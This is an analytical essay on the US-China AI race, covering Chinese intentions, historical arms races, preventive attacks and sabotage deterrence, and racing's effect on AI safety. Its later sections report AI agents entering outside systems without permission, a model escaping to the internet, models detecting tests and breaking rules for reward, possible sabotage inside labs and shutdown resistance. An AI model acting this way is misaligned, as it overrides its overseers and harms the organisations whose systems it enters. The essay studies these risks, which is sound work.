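*America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. The comparison fits the civilian plans well but the armed forces less well. The People's Liberation Army wants AI that lets it decide faster than an enemy, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, explains in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That goal doesn't require superintelligence either, but pursuing it still puts China in military competition with the United States.

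Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, concludes in his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, are more cautious. They find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

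The cautious claim is easier to support. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion is about who tells the story of a race, and that story could have later turned out to be true even if Americans invented it. A secret Chinese programme would also leave few public traces. But a government that expected a decisive advantage from AI would have good reason to stop its companies from publishing their best models, and Chinese companies were still publishing theirs in 2026. A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing, though, since it gains customers and gives away little that the leader lacks. If Chinese companies took the lead and Beijing still let them publish, that would be much stronger evidence that it was not racing.

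### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies name AGI as their aim. Liang Wenfeng has said since DeepSeek's early days that AGI is its goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He was also announcing more spending on data centres for Alibaba's cloud business, so he had a commercial reason to make big promises.

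Some Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception.

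A Chinese company, like an American one, can pursue AGI without wanting its country to dominate the world. But this may not matter much to a rival government, because if a Chinese company built AGI for commercial reasons, the state could take control of it afterwards. The companies' aims are therefore the best evidence that China might reach AGI early, while the government's plans are better evidence of how hard the country is trying.

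### Growing talk of superintelligence

Chinese discussion of superintelligence grew in 2026, much of it about the dangers. In January, People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, published an interview with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He wanted countries to avoid an AI arms race, and to go a little more slowly if that made superintelligence safer. He said that making superintelligence safe for everyone would require international cooperation, even if building the first one might not. An English version of the interview, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), carries a note that the views are not necessarily the paper's own. In July, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) published a report on the risks of the "superintelligence era".

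In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. On the same day, the journal published an essay by the philosopher Zhou Guoping (2026), who sees no sign that AI will become conscious and calls it a machine that depends on people for data, computing power and algorithms. The Party does not seem to have settled on one view of what AI might become.

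### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

*Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese government responded within two days to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had asked for China's cooperation in slowing down, but also for continued limits on its access to advanced chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks this leaves Beijing with the obvious question of what cooperation would look like if Washington also held back China's computing power.

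Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an account of AI's dangers the day after Amodei's essay. He worried about propaganda, espionage and cyberattacks, and about leading countries using national security as an excuse to restrict technology and monopolise standards. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no mention in his account of the calls to slow down, and Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* points out that he did not mention human extinction. Chen's fears give China reasons to want its own strong AI even if it has no interest in superintelligence.

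The rejection became more explicit at a forum in Hong Kong, which Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026) dates to 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. The speakers also saw room to cooperate with Washington on safety. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes them as Chinese leaders, but they were advisers and scholars.

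These answers show that China will not slow down merely because American companies ask it to, but not that it is racing to build superintelligence. A country that wanted AI only for its economy would also refuse a pause that kept it permanently in second place.

### What China could do if it changed course

Advocates of racing can reply that China's present intentions don't matter, because it could start racing later. Its companies already know how to build strong models, and its government, which has more power over them than Washington has over American companies, could order them to pool their chips. America has 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 percent. If five companies shared America's portion equally, each would have 14 percent, so a single project with all of China's computing power could come close to matching any one of them.

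That comparison makes China's position look stronger than it is. China's computing power is scattered across many sites and kinds of chip, which makes it hard to use for one large training run, and using all of it that way would leave Chinese businesses without AI services. China would need years to grow much beyond the 10 percent because it cannot yet make or buy enough advanced chips.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot make up for missing chips. There has been no large return of talent to China either. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Her evidence weakens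 Aschenbrenner's case that China could quickly become a serious competitor, though stealing a finished model would get around most of these limits.

Whether the United States should race now depends partly on how quickly China could start racing. In a trust dilemma, restraint makes sense only if China is likely enough to hold back too until AGI arrives, so a peaceful Chinese plan published in 2025 is not enough to justify it. But if a Chinese race would take years to build up and American intelligence would notice it, the United States could hold back at first and respond later. Waiting would be riskier if China could switch within weeks or in secret.

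### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States has twice raced against a rival that turned out to be far behind. The first was Nazi Germany. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many scientists who joined the Manhattan Project believed Germany was ahead.

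The German army concluded in 1942 that an atomic bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. The remaining researchers worked on a small reactor but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago managed in December 1942. American investigators learned how little Germany had done when they found a physicist's papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but the project continued. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

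The second case was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961 the Soviet Union actually had four. Satellite photographs, which began to arrive in August 1960, helped convince American officials that there was no gap, and in October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was ahead. The country still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

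The fear of a German bomb was reasonable when the project began, since the evidence was thin and defeat could have been catastrophic. It is harder to defend how little changed once better evidence arrived. By then, both programmes had budgets, staff and new purposes.

Two examples of overestimated rivals do not prove that the United States is overestimating China, because governments also underestimate rivals. American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

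### Whether American racing makes a Chinese race more likely

The wartime project also helped start a race with a different country, the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He guessed the work had become secret and urged Stalin to build a bomb. Spies told Moscow much more, and after Hiroshima Stalin made the bomb a top priority. The Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually, but the American project gave it a reason to hurry and proof that a bomb would work.

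Something similar followed the missile gap. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to offset the American advantage, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. But it is hard to tell how much of the Soviet buildup was a reaction to the United States and how much came from the Soviets' own ambition. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary in the late 1970s, complained that the Soviets built weapons whether the Americans were building or cutting theirs.

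American policy has strengthened China's wish for self-reliance in AI. Yang argues that outside pressure often spurs innovation, and that blocked access to foreign technology can push China to develop its own chips and software. But China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so the controls sped up an existing policy.

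There is less evidence that American talk of AGI has drawn the Chinese state into a race for it. Two years after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project, no comparable Chinese project was publicly known. Rendall and colleagues still warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold. This may not have happened yet partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The *Qiushi* article suggests that this may be changing in China. If Chinese leaders come to share Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence can do, an American attempt to build it first will look much more threatening to them than it did in 2024.

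Racing in case China races later therefore carries its own risk, and it is unclear when the United States would be safe enough to stop. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead they would need before accepting a slower pace, and nobody had a clear answer.

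## Does racing make war more likely?

A race to build superintelligence can create a security dilemma, because a state that only wants to protect itself may still frighten its rivals. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when defensive measures look like offensive ones and attackers have the advantage.

AI meets the first condition almost perfectly. The same data centre can run software that reads hospital scans or plans air strikes, and outsiders cannot see which it is running. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that a state could easily disguise military AI work as civilian work. No one knows whether AI will favour attackers, but believing that it will gives a government a reason to act early.

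Racing adds to the fear because racers announce what they hope to gain. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives Chinese and Russian leaders good reason to worry. A country that developed the same technology without promising to dominate anyone would probably look less dangerous.

AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that rapid growth might ease conflicts over scarce resources, and that AI could help states monitor agreements and avoid misunderstandings. But countries do not need to race to get these benefits, and a race could lead to war in at least three ways. A state might attack a rival that is close to a breakthrough, misjudge a rival's strength, or have too little time to think in a crisis.

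### Attacking before a rival's breakthrough

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists many ways to attack an AI programme. A state could fire missiles at data centres, cut their power, corrupt the models or assassinate researchers.

States have attacked nuclear programmes in similar ways. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. An open attack on American or Chinese data centres would be far more dangerous for the attacker than any of these, because either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

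Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will come to dominate it, and expects an attack to cut that chance to 10 percent. If it considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, it should attack only if the attack has less than a 10 percent chance of causing nuclear war. If it considers nuclear war ten times as bad, the limit falls to 1 percent. The risk from a missile strike would probably exceed that limit, but the risk from an untraceable cyberattack might not. Limited and secret attacks are therefore the more likely danger, though they could still escalate.

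*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines the conditions that make preventive war attractive, applies them to three scenarios, and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the paper, give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to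 AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that a state without AGI would have to act on a forecast, while a state that already had it would know what AGI could do and might have better weapons. If they are right, the danger of war would continue after the United States won the race, because Washington might be tempted to attack China's programme before China caught up.

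Mueller adds that China may not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. He thinks the danger depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe about it, so he advises a leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. The US government would find this difficult, because American companies' claims about AGI get more attention than its own, and exaggeration helps those companies attract investors.

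### The dilemma of secrecy

Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing to build superintelligence faces a problem whether or not it can keep its work secret. If spies can steal the research, rivals will keep up. If the research stays secret, rivals who expect the project to succeed may see force as the only way to stop it. Better security can also make an attack easier, because moving the project to a few guarded sites leaves fewer targets.

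They think a rival could attack without launching a full nuclear strike. It might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that Washington would accept a limited loss rather than escalate. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, but a conventional attack or a cyberattack would not break that promise.

They allow three exceptions, in which a country could race without a serious risk of war:

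- Its rivals do not yet understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the country has no need to race either.
- It can hide how close it is to success. They think this is unlikely, since rivals can watch its construction sites, energy use, chip supplies and leading researchers.
- Its rivals expect to win. They will then prefer to keep racing, but the race must be very close, which leaves the leader no time to spend on safety.

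The first exception is less contradictory than the paper suggests. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China might start racing later, so the United States could have a reason to race while China was still unaware of the danger. Much of the evidence about China's government fits this case, which may be partly why nobody has attacked a data centre to stop a breakthrough. But a country relying on this exception has to hope its rival stays unaware while its own companies and politicians talk about world domination.

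The choice between leaking and not leaking is also too stark. A rival that is only months behind, as China is, can still hope to catch up peacefully. Aschenbrenner's demand for tighter security in American laboratories is therefore more dangerous than it looks, because security that preserved a long lead would leave the rival no peaceful way to catch up. Poor security is also dangerous, because criminals, as well as rivals, could steal a powerful model.

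### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to promote stability. They expect any state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence to provoke sabotage, and they want governments to make that threat explicit so that no state tries. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Wang is the executive who told Trump earlier in 2025 that America must win the AI war.

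The threats would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a dangerous project, then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could openly disable data centres with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb them. The main trigger would be AI research that runs without human direction, because this could produce an intelligence explosion. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals panicked.

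Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would destroy a rival's AI project before the project succeeded. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that retaliation would be unreliable and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, and that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. That is true, but a victim might then blame the wrong country and strike back at it.

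Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are only months apart, and that governments would have enough foresight to act. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, shares the doubt about foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could quickly widen a small gap, and that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely prepare sabotage operations. The second answer is more convincing, because agencies can prepare to sabotage a project without being sure that the project will succeed, while a wider gap in software would still have to become a military advantage.

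Whether sabotage would work is harder to settle. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the plan in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. One of them restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more fragile. They argue that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have poor security, and that a powerful state could block supply chains for months or years. Their examples show that a state could delay a project, but the project's owner could start again if it had other data centres and copies of its models.

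The RAND critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. If sabotage would succeed 70 percent of the time, continuing still offers a 30 percent chance of superintelligence, while giving up offers none. Abecassis similarly argues that losing a project would not be a severe enough penalty to stop a determined state.

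Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it fails to deter. The racing state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. They expect most states to back down before that point. This reply makes MAIM look more like a way to slow a race than to prevent one. The threat could deter more effectively if attackers also imposed losses outside the AI project, but that would bring them closer to war.

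Governments would also have to decide when to attack. Abecassis warns that an intelligence explosion might take only days or weeks, too little time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite forecasts of months to years and say that governments could choose an earlier trigger. They also defend some vagueness about the trigger. The United States, for example, has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

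But vagueness is riskier when the forbidden activity develops gradually inside a company. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to check what share of the research at a company like Anthropic has been handed to AI, let alone decide what share would justify an attack. The RAND critics fear that states could start a war based on such poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their plan. They are partly right, since states can sabotage one another even if no one recommends it. But a policy of sabotage would encourage governments to prepare more operations and to consider launching them sooner.

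The plan also conflicts with ordinary defence because, as Mueller points out, an AI industry cannot be both as well protected as possible and deliberately vulnerable. He suggests that a country could discourage attacks by protecting its industry, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals. American companies own most of the targets and would be unlikely to leave them exposed to reassure China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making the industry more resilient and concentrating on avoiding disaster instead of winning the race.

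### Misjudging the balance of power

States can also end up at war because each expects to win. James Fearon argued in a 1995 article that because both sides suffer losses in a war, they should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Suppose both know that country A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over a territory worth 100, and that each would suffer losses worth 15. A expects 45 from the war and B expects 25, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 45 and 75. But if B secretly has new weapons and thinks its own chance is 80 percent, it expects 65 from fighting. A doesn't know about the weapons and still expects 45, so no division of the territory can satisfy both.

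AI makes such disagreements more likely because its capabilities are harder to measure than missiles are to count. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of these capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Even a model's owner may not know how well it would perform against an enemy. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers had already disabled some of its weapons.

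Racing gives both sides less time to test their AI systems and more reason to hide them, which is the weakness in Kreps's case for speed. If rivals cannot follow each other's progress, each new model could change the balance of power before either side had understood the last one. AI systems that act without permission would add to the confusion. If one side's cyber agent attacked a target without authorisation, the other side might see it as the start of a war.

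### Less time to decide

An army that uses AI to find targets and plan attacks can act faster than one that waits for people. Its enemy then has less time to respond and a stronger reason to automate as well. Rendall and colleagues fear that the pressure to automate could extend to decisions about nuclear weapons, for example if a weaker state worried that a sudden attack would destroy its arsenal before its leaders could act.

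The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which could help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders, is a partial precedent for giving AI a role in nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and other nuclear powers have given similar assurances. But a country could keep these promises and still let AI prepare the warnings and recommendations that leaders act on, and in a crisis leaders might have only minutes to question them.

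In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A better system might not have made the mistake, and AI could help leaders who are tired, frightened or misinformed. But Rendall and colleagues warn that AI can miss things people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy could deceive it. They cite the researcher Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI built to expect strictly rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials avoided.

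Armed forces would automate to some extent without a race. Racing makes automation more dangerous because armed forces in a race are more likely to adopt systems before testing them properly, as Hegseth's order to accept imperfect alignment suggests. A race for military AI could cause this problem even if superintelligence never arrived.

### Taiwan

The most obvious place for a crisis is Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with most of its factories on the island, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs for AI. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

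China would gain little by seizing TSMC's factories. They depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and fighting could easily destroy them. But American developers rely on TSMC far more than Chinese ones do, partly because export controls already stop Chinese companies from buying its best AI chips. If Chinese leaders believed they were about to lose a race for a decisive advantage, stopping production might seem worthwhile even if they could not use the factories. A blockade could stop production without an attack on American soil.

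Taiwan's chips may also discourage war. China's economy still needs many of the island's less advanced chips, and the United States has more reason to defend a supplier it cannot quickly replace. American factories could reduce that dependence, though this would take years and might make the United States less willing to fight for Taiwan. Mueller expects that if a war began for other reasons, each side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its army or economy. The chip supply therefore connects the AI race to a dispute that could lead to war even if no one believes in superintelligence.

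### Simulation games and past arms races

No war over advanced AI has happened, so researchers have tried to learn from games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators observed in 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Players act as governments and technology companies and decide what to research and how to treat the other players, while facilitators judge the results.

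Races repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Katzke and Futerman report that players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Without a treaty that protected other countries' independence, these players could see a rival's use of radically transformative AI as a threat to their existence. Players made international agreements in many games but often had trouble keeping them. Thefts and cyberattacks also changed the course of the race.

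The games show that people placed in such a race can find reasons to fight, but not how often real governments would. The designers decided that transformative AI was possible and how powerful it would be, so the games assume an answer to one of the main disputed questions. The players also did not risk losing real cities. The findings come from the facilitators' experience, and there was no comparison group of similar games without a race.

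In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the two world wars once for each pair of countries that fought. When Paul Diehl changed the counting method and the definition of an arms race, most of the link between arms races and war disappeared.

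Another weakness of Wallace's method was that he looked only at countries already in a dispute, so he would have missed any disputes that arms races deterred. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this problem by studying pairs of rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. It identified periods when both rivals were rapidly building up their armed forces, and found that these arms races made both military disputes and wars more likely.

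This is better evidence that arms races are dangerous, but it does not prove that they cause wars. States that expect to fight have good reason to arm, so the same hostility could produce both the arms race and the war. The study is also about conventional forces, while much of the AI race consists of research by private companies in two countries with nuclear weapons. In the closest nuclear precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union came near to war but never fought each other directly.

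## Does racing make AI itself less safe?

A country that avoids war can still be harmed by its own AI. Developers shape a model's goals by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing the goals directly, and Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. The reward may be a poor measure of what people want, so a capable system finds an unintended way to earn it. Or the system may behave well in training for reasons nobody knows, then behave differently elsewhere. Tests can miss the problem because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

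Unreliable AI may first threaten national security inside the companies that develop it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists sabotage by AI systems working inside AI companies among the dangers it prepares for. Such a system could influence the training of its successors and distort the evidence people use to judge its safety. Anthropic expects that systems in government could later pose the same danger. An unreliable system in an intelligence service would resemble a spy with a high security clearance, but without a foreign government directing it.

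Switching off a superintelligent system might not work either. Rendall and colleagues argue that a shutdown would keep the system from achieving almost any goal it had, so it would have reason to copy itself or persuade people not to shut it down. How likely this is remains disputed. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

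### How competition reduces safety

Racing leaves less time to study each model before the next one arrives, and it draws people and computing power away from safety work. The losses of time and staff multiply. As a made-up example, suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and six months to study each model, or 1,200 person-months of work. If racing halves the time and the company moves 50 researchers to building the next model, only 450 person-months remain.

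Competitors also keep more secrets. Rendall and colleagues expect this to hinder public debate about the risks, and they think a race would make it much harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety. If one laboratory discovers a dangerous flaw and tells nobody, its rivals may build the same flaw into their own models.

The least cautious developer can end up deciding for everyone. Even responsible developers will disagree about whether a system is safe, and any one of them can release it despite the others' doubts. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would release it would be 41 percent. Only a handful of companies can build frontier models, which limits the problem for now. But Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study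 that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make companies spend heavily on preventing many types of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. A company loses customers if its model deletes their files, but a small chance of a disaster does not affect its sales.

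### Why a more decisive technology is harder to control

Katzke and Futerman argue that the power that makes superintelligence seem worth racing for also makes losing control of it more dangerous and more likely. They start from the racers' premise that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power. If people lost control of such a system, the country that built it would face a threat its armed forces could not stop. Losing control would also be more likely because much of the military value of superintelligence would come from its ability to act alone, whereas nuclear weapons need people to launch them.

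The premise also requires very fast progress, because rivals could match gradual gains. To pull away, the leader would probably need AI that improves itself. Methods that control today's models might then fail on much stronger ones, and researchers would have little time to invent replacements.

If AI progress became ten times as fast, as the calculation based on Ho and Whitfill's estimates suggests it could, a five-week safety test would span about a year of progress at today's pace. Slow tests are already a problem. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models make biological weapons easier to produce, and reports that stronger models are available before such studies end.

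Advocates of racing cannot easily reject the claim about severity, since it follows almost directly from the belief in a decisive advantage. The claim about likelihood is weaker. If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, researchers could do the same amount of work in fewer weeks. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, and their argument applies mainly to people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. Someone who expects slower progress can worry less about losing control, but also has less reason to race.

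### Evidence that competition changes conduct

OpenAI worried in its Charter that the last stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", aline quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). It is harder to establish whether competition has had this effect.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on 338 people, who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe move also brought a larger immediate payoff. But each unsafe move increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

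The two researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe moves either, but the rival's behaviour did. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds of a player making one too were about 1.8 times as high. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less robust.

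Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on them. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without one. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A developer that shares the harm with the rest of the world might be even less careful.

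Evidence about real companies is mostly indirect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never gave its alignment team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Both fit the theory, but companies also break promises and rush for reasons unrelated to rivals.

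### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case because it cited competitors as part of the reason for its decision. In 2023 it published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, so competitors can also copy each other's caution.

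In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise. It reasoned that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others kept building AI without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

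Anthropic now promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay for as long as its lead remains significant. If all its close competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise if a close competitor is careless, which is the situation a race is most likely to produce. A player in a trust dilemma behaves the same way, holding back only if the others do. The version of the policy that Anthropic put into force in July 2026 still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

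Anthropic had other reasons for the rewrite besides competition. It found that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also said that no company could meet the highest security standard without government help. But Firstpost reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

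People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal view posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A LessWrong commenter on the post replied that it would be odd to read the earlier promises of delay as depending on what others did. On either reading, Anthropic became less willing to bind itself because it expected rivals to be careless. This does not show that Anthropic tested any model less, and the new policy requires it to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

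### Whether haste caused the incidents of 2026

Several developers' agents reached outside systems without permission in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. In September another OpenAI model gained limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

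The published accounts give more immediate causes than the race. OpenAI traced the September escape to a configuration error, and Anthropic's incidents also began with badly configured tests. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. A laboratory that was not racing could also make a configuration error or have models that learn to break rules.

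Some circumstantial evidence suggests haste. The September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced that it had interrupted training to secure its research environments. During a second pause, OpenAI's own agents found previously unknown flaws within days. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI could have looked for such flaws earlier, which suggests that it was improving its models faster than it was securing its training environments. But it may not have known where to look until something went wrong. To blame the race, investigators would need evidence that staff skipped checks or were refused more time because a competitor was close.

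### Developers that stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 despite the competition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI accepted significant costs and delays to its research. Extra monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

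After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

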